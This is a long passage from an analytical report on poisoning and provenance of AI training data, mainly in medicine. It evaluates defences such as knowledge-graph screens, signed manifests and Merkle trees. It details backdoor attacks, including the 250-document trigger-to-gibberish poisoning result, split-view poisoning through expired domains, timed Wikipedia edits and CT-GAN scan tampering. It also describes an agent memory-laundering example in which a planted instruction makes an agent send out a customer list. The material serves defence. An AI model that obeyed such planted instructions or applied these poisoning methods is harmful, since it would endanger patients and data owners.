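Alber and colleagues proposed a defence that compares the claims in the model's output with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them. Their graph, BIOS, draws on PubMed papers and held 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 triplets after they removed synonyms.

The screen has four steps. Take the sentence "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", an example from the study:

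1. GPT-4, a commercial language model, extracts the claim as a triplet: aspirin / does not treat / hemorrhagic stroke.
2. A smaller model finds the closest match in the graph's vocabulary, here aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke. This step allows for different wording, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains the exact term, the screen uses that.
3. The software looks for the matched triplet in the graph. The graph has no such triplet, so the provisional verdict is "false".
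4. The software checks the original claim for a negation. It finds "does not", reverses the verdict and correctly accepts the sentence.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall, or sensitivity). Its precision was 80.3%, meaning about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful. Overall, 78.1% of its classifications were correct.

These figures make the screen look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose that a share *h* of the test passages was harmful. The screen missed 0.081*h*. To arrive at a precision of 80.3%, it must also have raised false alarms on about 0.2255*h*. Together, these errors account for the 21.9% of verdicts that were wrong:

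0.081*h* + 0.2255*h* = 0.219, so *h* ≈ 0.71

About 71% of the test passages were harmful and 29% were harmless. The screen wrongly flagged 16% of all passages, or about 56% of the harmless ones.

Most chatbots produce far fewer harmful passages than that. If 70 out of 1,000 passages were harmful, the screen would catch 64 of them, but at the same error rate it would also flag about 525 of the 930 harmless ones. About nine in ten warnings would be false, and a clinician would soon start ignoring them.

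Gaps in the graph cause some false alarms, because the screen treats a missing fact as a false one. The team also tried UMLS, a medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health that records few relations other than synonyms. Recall rose to 94.5%, but precision fell to 72.1% because the screen flagged nearly everything. Extracting triplets from the text also causes errors. When the team skipped that step and tested the screen on triplets from the graph and scrambled versions of them, it made almost no mistakes.

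NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, describes the method as nearly instant and easy to run on consumer hardware. That can hardly be true of the whole tested version, because its first step sent the text to GPT-4.

### What a source ranking would have caught

The simulation can't be used to measure how well a ranking works, because the researchers put the false articles straight into the training text, with no source to rank. If an attacker had instead published the articles on the open web, a developer who excluded all seven vulnerable datasets would block every one, whereas the screen misses 8% of harmful passages. The developer would also lose more than a quarter of the medical concepts, most of them presumably from honest text.

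The two checks differ most in what they get wrong:

| Text | Ranking that admits only stable datasets | Knowledge-graph screen |
|---|---|---|
| False article on a new website | Blocks it | Usually flags the claim when the model repeats it |
| False claim in a little-read Wikipedia article | Admits it | Usually flags the claim when the model repeats it |
| Outdated treatment in an old PubMed paper | Admits it | May accept the claim, since the graph draws on PubMed |
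| True new finding on a hospital's website | Blocks it | May flag it, if the graph does not have it yet |
| Backdoor text without any medical claim | Blocks it if it comes from the open web | Has nothing to check |

The screen checks content against facts from papers that the developer has decided to trust, so it still depends on a judgement about sources. If a false claim became common enough in PubMed to enter the graph, it would pass the screen.

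### Why 250 documents are enough

Alber and colleagues express their dose as a share of the training text, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that this share did not determine whether the attacks it tested succeeded. Bigger models train on more text, but that did not make them safer from these attacks, because an attacker would not have to publish proportionally more to poison them.

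The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The poison created a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

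In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. This held even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

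They found the same pattern in other settings. A 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and how well it learned this depended on the number of poisoned examples it had seen, regardless of their share of the training data. In fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, they taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result.

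### The trouble with "99.9% trusted"

Even if 99.9% of a developer's training text comes from trusted sources, the remaining 0.1% of a large collection is still a lot of text. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total.

| Training text | Untrusted 0.1% | How many times the poison would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 12 million tokens | 29 |
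| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 260 million tokens | 620 |
| 2 trillion tokens (LLaMA 2) | 2 billion tokens | 4,800 |

The last row goes beyond the sizes that Souly and colleagues tested. Still, the table shows that the metric gets weaker as models grow, because the developer reports the same 99.9% each time while the amount of poison the collection could contain increases with its size.

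To leave too little room for *N* poisoned documents of *L* tokens each in a collection of *T* tokens, the trusted share must exceed

1 − (*N* × *L*) / *T*

For the 13-billion-parameter model, this is 99.99984%. No ranking of websites is likely to be that accurate. The attack could also succeed even if almost all of the untrusted text were honest. In the 260-billion-token collection, the untrusted 0.1% would hold about 155,000 documents of this length, and poisoning one in 620 of them would be enough.

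The share of data that comes from trusted sources has a similar weakness. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. A developer who counted Wikipedia as trusted could truthfully report that 99.9% of the data was trusted and still include far more poisoned text than the attack needs.

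A count of unvetted documents would be more informative than a percentage, and the developer could also report how many of them could have come from one person. A cap on documents per unvetted site would at least force an attacker to use many sites. But the failure of 100 documents in this experiment doesn't make 100 a safe cap, since another behaviour might take fewer.

The gibberish these poisoned models produced is easy to notice, and a patient would not act on it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could make a model recommend a wrong dose in plausible language, or whether the backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a public chatbot. In the German-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

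The constant number of poisoned articles also may not apply to an attack like the one by Alber and colleagues, which needs no trigger. A trigger phrase is rare, so hardly any other text contradicts what the model learns about it. False claims about vaccines are contradicted by all the accurate text about vaccines in the training data, and the amount of that text grows with the collection. The estimate of 40,000 articles for LLaMA 2 assumes that the number of poisoned articles must grow in proportion to the collection. If the number were constant instead, about 1,750 might be enough. Neither study tested which assumption is right for medical misinformation, and the answer may vary by topic. Medication names were among the rarest of the 60 topics in The Pile, so less text would contradict false claims about an uncommon drug than false claims about depression or stroke.

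### The disease that does not exist

A case from 2024 shows how a respectable host can make false text look reliable. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen use. Her team described it in two posts on Medium, a blogging site, and in two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies that have not been peer reviewed.

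Anyone who read the papers could see they were jokes. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the lead author's name translates to "lying loser", that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and that at least one paper stated that it was made up. The disease's name was also a clue. In *Wie eine Forscherin ChatGPT Bixonimanie als neue Krankheit verkaufte*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung, Osmanovic Thunström points out that doctors would never call an eye disease a "mania", which is a psychiatric term.

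Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Perplexity, an AI search service, claimed that one person in 90,000 had it. Some chatbots brought it up when users had only described discoloured eyelids.

Osmanovic Thunström made up a disease to show how training data shape a chatbot's answers, and she told her story in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The first blog post about the disease appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April. Kleine Zeitung reports that Copilot repeated the claim soon after the blog posts. Companies usually need months to train and release a model, and Copilot can search the web while it answers, so its first answers probably came from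 a web search rather than from training data.

Live search is therefore the more likely cause of the April answers, although the press accounts do not confirm this. Later answers could have come from either search or training, since newer models may have trained on the posts and papers. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* includes replies from OpenAI and Google defending their newer models, but neither reply, as reported, distinguishes training from search. A researcher could distinguish them by asking the same model about the disease with search turned off, and by comparing models that finished training before and after March 2024.

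Even a perfect provenance record for the training data would not have stopped an answer based on live search. The developer would also have to rank sources each time the chatbot looks something up.

Preprint servers are hard to rank as sources. They host a lot of genuine research, but Osmanovic Thunström called preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" because anything can end up there. A developer who gives a whole server one grade will either exclude genuine research or include joke papers in the training data.

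Within two years, references to the invented disease had also spread from a blog to one of the most trusted sources in The Pile. A paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, cited one of the fake preprints as real research, and Cureus articles appear in PubMed Central, which Alber and colleagues grade as stable. Cureus retracted the paper in March 2026, but the retraction helps only developers who check for it, and it can't remove the text from a model already trained on it.

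Automatically ranking web pages could make things worse if the ranking treated professional style as a sign of quality. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) describes a test of nine language models with over a million prompts, in which the models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a Viewpoint article, gives larger figures for what seems to be the same study, 3.4 million prompts and 20 models, and argues that clinical language itself signals credibility. The test is not direct evidence about training, because the false claims were in the prompts. But a language model that grades web pages would also receive them in its prompts, and might make the same mistake.

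### The price of approved sources

Goh and colleagues advise developers to use reputable sources with plenty of human moderation, and to document where the text came from and how they filtered it. Goh and colleagues also want hospital IT staff to verify these records before anyone uses the model. The strictest version of this advice would be to train only on approved sources, such as PubMed, official guidelines and selected textbooks.

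Such a list may be too short to provide enough training text. Alber and colleagues used about 23.5 million PubMed abstracts in one of their experiments. At an assumed average of 300 tokens each, the abstracts total about 7 billion tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough for a model with 350 million parameters, smaller than any in either experiment. Full papers would add a lot more text, but a model trained on PubMed would still learn little about how patients describe their symptoms.

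Most of the papers in PubMed are in English, so a chatbot for Estonian or Swahili speakers would have little approved text to learn from. The evidence on poisoning has the same language gap. Alber and colleagues used only the English questions from MedQA, one of their five benchmarks, though it also has questions in Chinese.

Approved sources can also be slow. During an outbreak, a health ministry may post new advice months before a journal publishes a paper about it, but somebody would have to add the ministry and its counterparts in other countries to the list. Old papers about treatments that doctors have abandoned also remain in PubMed, and a ranking by host gives them the same grade as this year's trials.

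The developer could compromise by taking general language from the whole web but accepting medical documents only from approved sources. This would discard less text. TechSpot reports that documents on the 60 topics made up about 4.5% of The Pile. If 27.4% of them came from vulnerable datasets, the developer would lose only about 1.2% of all documents. This estimate is rough because the 27.4% refers to concepts, not documents, and medicine has far more than 60 topics. The compromise would block most false medical articles, provided the developer's software recognised them as medical. It would not block the poison that Souly and colleagues used, which consisted of ordinary text, a trigger and gibberish.

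Alber and colleagues tried three ways to repair poisoned models, and none significantly reduced harmful passages. They trained a model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts to consult, and instructed it to follow evidence-based medicine. The trials were small, and the search for abstracts returned only nine different ones. The models also had not been trained to follow instructions, so these methods might work better on a finished chatbot.

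Most medical developers can't choose the text their model was first trained on. Goh and colleagues note that training a large model from scratch is impractical for most of them, so they fine-tune an open model instead. Even if a hospital approves every document it adds, its model has still been trained on whatever the original developer collected from the web.

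## Signed records that tie a dataset to its maker

A hospital can vouch for its data by signing it. In 2021, Stokes and colleagues proposed a cryptographic check called VAMP. The maker of a dataset signs a record of its contents, and the developer verifies that record before training a model.

VAMP extends AMP, a system for news media described in *AMP* (2020). The BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Microsoft and the New York Times use AMP in the Project Origin alliance, which lets viewers verify that a video came from its publisher. Stokes and colleagues apply the same methods to training data, the software that trains a model and the finished model.

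### The steps from dataset to model

Suppose a hospital wants to publish 20,000 labeled chest scans. It first computes a cryptographic hash of the scans and labels. VAMP uses the SHA-2 family of hash functions, which includes SHA-256. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The hospital then writes a manifest, a small file that lists the hashes and some facts about the dataset. The key fields are an identifier, the location of the master copy, the file format, a copyright notice and references to the manifests of any datasets this one was made from. Stokes and colleagues kept the media system's list of key fields unchanged. None of the key fields covers the collection dates, the patients or the person who assigned the labels, so a manifest doesn't replace the documentation checklist that the Kaggle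 datasets failed.

Next, the hospital signs the manifest with its private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but the developer has to know that this key belongs to the hospital, so the hospital obtains a certificate, a statement linking its name to its public key. A certificate authority, which verifies applicants' identities, signs the statement. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate, called X.509, to check that a website is genuine.

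The hospital can put the manifest inside the dataset file or store it separately. Many datasets are plain text files, and inserting anything into them can break the software that reads them. For a plain text file such as training.csv, the hospital can save the manifest in the same folder under the name training.csv.man or put it in an online database.

The hospital also uploads the manifest to the VAMP service, which records it, or its hash, in a ledger. A ledger is a list that accepts new entries but whose old entries can't be changed without detection. This one runs on trusted hardware, processors that shield a running program even from the computer's owner. A signature alone is poor evidence of when someone signed, because the signer's clock may be wrong or deliberately set back, but the ledger preserves the order in which manifests arrived.

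After downloading the scans, the developer verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The developer checks the training software the same way, and each package may have a different signer. If everything matches, the developer trains the model, hashes it and signs a manifest for it that points to the datasets' manifests. A second hospital that installs the model can verify that nobody has altered it and follow these pointers back to the scans.

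### One changed label

A file of eight labels is enough to see which check fails when. The hospital divides the file into four chunks of two labels each and signs a manifest with the four hashes. The fifth label is "cancer". Someone then breaks into the repository and changes it to "no cancer". The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Chunk | Labels | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded chunk |
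|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | b207 | b207 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | 91dc | 4e60 |
| 4 | 7 and 8 | 08ee | 08ee |

The signature is still valid because the intruder didn't change the manifest. The hash of the third chunk doesn't match, so the developer knows that someone changed label 5, label 6 or both. With a single hash of the whole file, the developer would have known only that something had changed.

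A more careful attacker would deal with the manifest as well:

| What the attacker does | Signature | Chunk hashes | Name on the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the label | Valid | Chunk 3 fails | Hospital |
| Changes the label and the hash in the manifest | Fails | All match | Hospital |
| Does both and signs the new manifest with their own key | Valid | All match | Attacker |
| Does both and signs with the hospital's stolen key | Valid | All match | Hospital |
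| Changes the label before the hospital signs | Valid | All match | Hospital |

If an attacker signs a dataset with their own key, the developer can detect it only by knowing which name to expect on the certificate. A developer who has never dealt with the hospital might accept a certificate for a research institute with a similar name.

If an attacker signs with a stolen key, the ledger could help, since it would contain two manifests for the same dataset. But a hospital that corrects its labels and publishes a new version also leaves two manifests, so the developer would have to ask the hospital which one is right. If the attacker changes the label before the hospital signs, the ledger contains only one manifest, in the right order, and the developer can't use it to detect the change.

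### Why datasets are hashed in pieces

Hashing a large dataset in chunks lets a developer use several processors at once, or verify data that arrive as a stream while the model trains. Chunks also suit neural networks, which learn from small groups of examples called minibatches. Developers usually find the best minibatch size by trial and error, so the hospital would have to hash the data for every size they might want.

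This adds little overhead. For 20,000 scans in minibatches of 32, 64 and 128, the manifest would need 625, 313 and 157 hashes, respectively. At 32 bytes each, all 1,095 take up about 35 kilobytes, less than a single scan. Reading and hashing the images is the bigger burden for the developer.

A Merkle tree makes the signed part smaller still. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. For the four chunks in the example, with *H* as the hash function and *h*₁ to *h*₄ as the chunk hashes:

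root = *H*( *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄) )

The changed label alters *h*₃, which alters the hash of the second pair and therefore the root. The hospital needs to sign only the root, and a developer can verify one scan out of 20,000 using 15 other hashes from the tree.

*Poisoned Acoustics*, the study of vehicle sounds, proposes such a tree, in which the hash for each recording also covers its label. The training program compares the tree's root with the signed root and stops if they differ. In the study's experiment, labeling 48 recordings of trucks, 0.5% of the dataset, as "car" caused the model to classify 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The result is less surprising because the 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training data.

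The paper concludes that only cryptographic defences are reliable against the attacks it describes, but its overview of controls also lists ordinary per-class accuracy figures as a way to reveal flipped labels. One of the attackers it considers is a compromised annotation company, which would sign its false labels just as it signs correct ones.

### What a valid signature proves

Stokes and colleagues spend only a few sentences on the trust model, which determines whose signatures count. Any standard certificate authority may issue the certificates. They found no need to change the media system's rules, and they expect dataset signers to be easier to identify than video publishers because there are far fewer datasets than videos.

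However, identifying the signer is more useful for news than for training data. A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't prove that the data are good. Someone watching a video mostly wants to know whether the BBC really broadcast it, but a developer who knows that a hospital published a scan still needs to find out whether the patient had cancer.

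The uploader of the Kaggle stroke dataset could have obtained a certificate and signed all 5,110 rows, and the dataset would then have passed every check in VAMP. The signature would have contradicted the papers that credited the data to clinics in Bangladesh or to McKinsey, but no one could have used it to trace the data to a patient.

VAMP lists insiders as a threat. Its design stops an insider who alters the data after signing and has no access to the key, but it does not check whether the data were already wrong when they were signed. It also does not specify how much a hospital should verify before signing.

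Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service on Microsoft's Azure platform, but their paper reports no poisoning experiments, so it does not show how many attacks the service would stop. They cite measurements from the media system for the ledger's speed.

They prefer cryptography to programs that look for poisoned data because such programs rely on statistics and so produce false positives and false negatives. A hash comparison almost never errs in detecting whether a file has changed, but it produces both kinds of error when used to detect poisoning, because it flags every harmless edit and misses every poisoned file that the maker signed.

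The 2024 recommendation is right about both integrity and availability attacks when the tampering happens after signing. The lack of an experiment hardly matters in this case, because the mathematics of hashes and signatures is well understood. However, the paper cannot show what share of realistic attacks happen after signing, or whether developers would run the checks.

### Web images that change after review

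Some evidence on both points comes from large collections of web images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get poisoned data into such a collection. Most earlier work had assumed that an attacker could.

To avoid storage costs and copyright or privacy problems, the maintainers of many of these collections publish a web address and caption for each image instead of the image itself. Each developer then downloads the images separately. A developer who downloads an image in 2023 gets whatever is at the address then, even if the maintainers reviewed a different image there in 2021. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference "split-view poisoning."

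The easiest way to carry out this attack is to buy a domain name after its owner stops paying for it, which gives the buyer control of every image address on that domain. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of about 408 million. Older collections were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in that time.

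The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten collections, recorded who requested the missing images, and returned only error messages. By a cautious count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

The buyer of a domain can replace an image but not its caption, so they also tested on their own computers whether such an attack would work. They replaced 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, choosing images whose captions suited the attack and whose domains together cost no more than $1,000. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. A second version of the attack, meant to make a filter reject a harmless picture as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time.

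Hashes stop an outsider from corrupting a dataset by changing the images at its listed addresses. The maintainer publishes the hash of each image next to its address, and the developer's software discards any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six collections added such hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they had recorded.

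The hashes must be computed from the images themselves, though, and somebody has to check them. One earlier release of LAION data contained hashes of the address and caption, which would still match after someone replaced the image. Two older collections of celebrity faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, included proper hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one verified them. Three large collections that appeared after the researchers' warning had no hashes.

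None of these collections is medical, and a hospital that puts its own files in a repository doesn't depend on other people's domains. The case matters more to a medical developer who starts from a general image model, because that model's developer may have downloaded the training images this way.

### The price of an exact match

Carlini and colleagues still had the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection from 2018, and compared them with what the same addresses returned in 2023:

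| State of the image in 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Online, hash matches | 1.1 million |
| Online, hash differs | 1.8 million |
| No longer online | 0.4 million |

A developer who enforced the hashes would lose 62% of the images that were still available. Almost none of the 1.8 million mismatches seem to have been malicious. The researchers looked for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found only one with more than ten images from the collection. It belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements. Website owners often change images by compressing them, cropping them or uploading a sharper version.

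The researchers found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M either. So the hashes protect against a cheap and effective attack that nobody is known to have carried out, and checking them discards a lot of good data.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on one, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

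Hashes also can't help if the data is poisoned before the maintainer computes them. Wikipedia offers downloadable copies of all its articles, made by a program that goes through them in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when the program would reach a given article. An attacker could insert a false sentence shortly before then. An editor may remove the sentence an hour later, but it will remain in the copy, and checking the copy against its hash won't reveal the problem because the hash was computed with the false sentence included. The estimate that an attacker could manipulate 6.5% of English Wikipedia is for this attack. For other languages, the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%.

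The researchers suggest waiting as a remedy. If Wikipedia held back each copy for a day and then applied the corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime, it would catch 90% of vandalism instead of 50%. A hospital could similarly leave a few weeks between labelling and signing, so that a second radiologist has time to object.

### Records of every step

VAMP handles a hospital's own harmless edits, such as removing patients' names, with a "transformation manifest", a new manifest that points to the old one. This works well for compressed files, because the developer can unpack the original and compare. It works less well for scans with names removed. The hospital can't release the originals, so the developer can't repeat the step and has to trust the hospital's account of it.

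Two later projects build on VAMP's ideas. One is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets a standard for signed records on photographs and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites VAMP and treats datasets as "ingredients" of a model. If a hospital fine-tunes an open language model on its own notes, the new model's record lists the open model and the notes as ingredients. This would have helped the developers in the previous section who inherited whatever text an earlier developer had collected, if the earlier developer had signed a record of that text.

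C2PA also recommends separate hash lists for the training data and the test data. An attacker can do damage without editing any files, by moving cases between the two groups or changing the order in which the model sees them. Signed lists for each group would expose cases moved between them after signing. They would also have revealed exact copies that appeared in both groups in the merged COVID-19 collections.

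The guidance illustrates its file formats with a model that outlines brain tumours, but this doesn't show that the formats are used in medicine. The example gives the same hash for the model's structure, its parameters and its training data. Three different files would not share a hash in practice, so the values are evidently placeholders.

The other project, Intel's *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), uses C2PA's format but has trusted hardware produce the record instead of the developer. In VAMP, the developer trains a model and then signs a statement about which data went into it, so a careless or dishonest developer could leave out a dataset. Atlas runs the training inside the trusted hardware, which hashes all inputs and outputs and signs the result with its own key. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so an outsider can trace a model's whole history in a public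 log.

This approach could make up for the missing originals of the chest scans. The hospital would run its name-removal program inside trusted hardware. Without seeing any patients' names, the developer would receive a signed record that the program had turned a file with one hash into a file with another. The record would not show whether the original label was correct.

In preliminary tests, Spoczynski and colleagues used Atlas while fine-tuning two existing language models, BERT and one that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time. Storing the results of earlier checks and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half compared with the first version of Atlas.

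As with VAMP, nobody tested the system by attacking it. Spoczynski and colleagues argue from its design that it would detect tampering, and the 8% measures only its overhead. Two of the open problems they list could complicate medical use. Support for the graphics processors on which most image models train was still incomplete, and they left federated learning for later work. They mention healthcare only to say that financial and healthcare institutions might want to verify every step.

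### How a label of origin gets lost

All of these systems depend on the record of origin surviving when people copy, merge or summarise the data. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does in signed training sets. The closest research is on the long-term memory of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and that save notes for later sessions. Its results apply to training data only by analogy.

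*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever somebody mentions backups. The agent summarises the page in its own words and saves the summary. When a user asks about backups weeks later, the agent finds what looks like its own harmless note and sends the list.

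This is laundering, and Louck describes three ways in which it happens. Each has a rough counterpart among datasets:

| In an agent's memory | A similar case with datasets |
|---|---|
| The agent rewrites untrusted text as its own note | Someone merges an untraceable file into a new collection under a new name |
| A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied | A respected repository or journal passes on a file that it never checked |
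| An attacker plants several copies to fake agreement | Authors defend a dataset by citing 25 other papers that used it |

Louck then proves three results about a simplified model of such a memory. First, a defence fails against laundering if it judges notes by their content or by a derivation record that the attacker can break. Second, the memory is unsafe unless each note is labelled with its origin when it is written. Third, a memory with these labels is safe if no later step can raise a label and if an untrusted note can trigger an action only when two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that specific action.

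A computer program verified the statements by checking every situation the model allows. The model is small, with three notes, at most two sessions and 3,270 possible situations for the safe design. Louck extends the safety result to larger memories with an argument done partly by hand. These results all assume that the label was correct when the system attached it, so for a dataset it still matters who signed and what they knew.

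The experiments fit the proof. Louck tested the defences on eight language models and counted how often a poisoned note led to a harmful action:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring notes by their content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing derivation | 0% | 47% |
| Permanent label of origin | 0% | 0% |

Scoring by content stopped every direct attack but none of the laundered ones. The same person designed the best-performing defence and the test, though the defence also blocked four attacks from other researchers' papers.

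The rule behind the permanent label is that anything derived from several sources is only as trustworthy as the worst of them, and it is simple enough to use for datasets. The merged Kaggle collection of 143,960 "patient records" would stay marked "untraceable" for as long as it contained untraceable rows. Papers that all used one file would count as one source.

Enforcing the rule would be much harder for datasets than for an agent's memory, where every note passes through a single gatekeeper. Anyone can strip the manifest from a dataset and upload the bare file elsewhere, and nobody sees every copy. A developer could refuse all data without a complete record. Louck tried an equally strict setting for the derivation tracer, and it blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear, while 74% of attacks that came through a trusted tool still succeeded.

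Even a correct label has limited value, as Karunanidhi (2026) found with another agent memory in *Utility Under Attack*. Labels in that memory record the channel through which a note arrived, but a note from a trusted channel can be false. When Karunanidhi added plain false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, until they made up 1.2% of the memory, the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that looked for suspicious content refused none of the 360 false notes, because they were untrue but otherwise ordinary.

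Giving much more weight to trusted channels restored some of the accuracy, as long as the useful notes came through them. Karunanidhi then tested a memory in which the notes with the right answers had come through untrusted channels. The ranking excluded all of those notes, and accuracy fell to 4%. A developer who accepted only signed scans could suffer a similar loss if most cases of a rare disease came from small clinics that had never set up a signing key.

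## Proving the origin of scans and patient records inside a hospital

A signature on a finished dataset protects it only after the hospital signs. By then the scans have crossed the hospital's network, spent months in its archive and been handled by several people, and someone could have altered them at any of these points.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested whether tampering with CT scans would be detected. They used an AI image generator to add lung tumours to some scans and remove them from others, then had three radiologists and a cancer-detection model diagnose the patients.

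### Tumours that were never there

The radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. The model had won a million-dollar contest for diagnosing lung cancer in 2017. In the first trial, they examined 80 scans: 30 with added tumours, 30 with tumours removed and 20 untouched. The radiologists didn't know that some of the scans were altered. In the second trial, the researchers told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans: five with added tumours, five with tumours removed, five untouched with cancer and five untouched without cancer.

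| Share of altered scans misdiagnosed | Tumour added | Tumour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, not warned | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, warned | 60% | 87% |
| Detection model | 100% | 100% |

On the untouched scans in the first trial, the radiologists and the model together made only one mistake, so the alterations caused nearly all the errors. The removal figures may be slightly too high, because in the paper's detailed results the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) and the model still detected cancer in four of the 30 patients.

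The warning helped much more with added tumours than with removed ones, perhaps because a removed tumour leaves nothing suspicious to examine. However, each percentage for the second trial comes from only 15 readings, since three radiologists each read five scans of each kind. The radiologists also suspected some genuine scans. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several fakes, which suggests that training could help, at least against this generator.

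Cruder forgeries were easy to spot. When the researchers used software to paste copies of real tumours into ten healthy scans, one radiologist identified all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Software might catch altered scans that people miss, and *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compares several detection programs. However, methods developed for photographs don't necessarily work on scans. Mirsky and colleagues tried one that looks for breaks in a camera's characteristic noise. Without further adaptation, it failed on their altered scans because the computation that builds a CT image also changes its noise. They concluded that the best way to detect the attack is to have the scanner sign every scan.

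### From a false diagnosis to a false training example

Mirsky and colleagues tested diagnosis and did not train a model on the altered scans, so their results don't show how much such scans would harm one. But they list sabotaging and falsifying research among the possible motives for tampering, and an altered scan could end up in a training set in at least three ways.

The first starts with an attack on a patient. Someone adds a fake tumour to a scan before the radiologist sees it, the radiologist reports cancer, and the scan and report go into the archive, where a research team later finds them. This may do less damage to a model than one would expect, because if the fake tumour looks real, a model that learns to call it cancer has learned roughly the right thing. The harm would be greater if the team took its labels from biopsies, which would find no cancer, so the model would learn to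 ignore what looks like a tumour.

An attacker who wants to harm the model would do better to alter the scan after the diagnosis. If the radiologist has already reported cancer and the attacker then removes the tumour from the archived image, the label "cancer" is attached to an image of a healthy lung. This has the same effect as label flipping, but an audit that compares the labels with the radiologists' reports would find no discrepancy.

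The third way doesn't require an attacker. Mirsky and colleagues altered scans from a public collection of lung scans and published the altered versions for others to study. If someone merged the two collections and lost the record of which scans were fake, as people lost track of sources in the merged COVID-19 collections, the merged collection could include scans of the same patient with and without cancer.

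### What the scanner and the radiologist can sign

DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, supports digital signatures. The US manufacturers' association NEMA publishes new editions of the standard frequently. The security rules in Part 15 describe two signatures relevant to proving a scan's origin.

The scanner or the software that creates an image can add a creator signature to it. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), this signature covers at least the pixels, the file's identification numbers and the equipment details. Service or installation engineers usually set up the signing key. The signature is optional, even for equipment that can produce it.

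The technician or physician who approves an image can add an authorization signature. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) describes this signature as a way to verify that the pixels are the same ones the signer saw. The hospital identifies the signer by a login or a smart card.

A scan with both signatures gives some indication of when an alteration took place:

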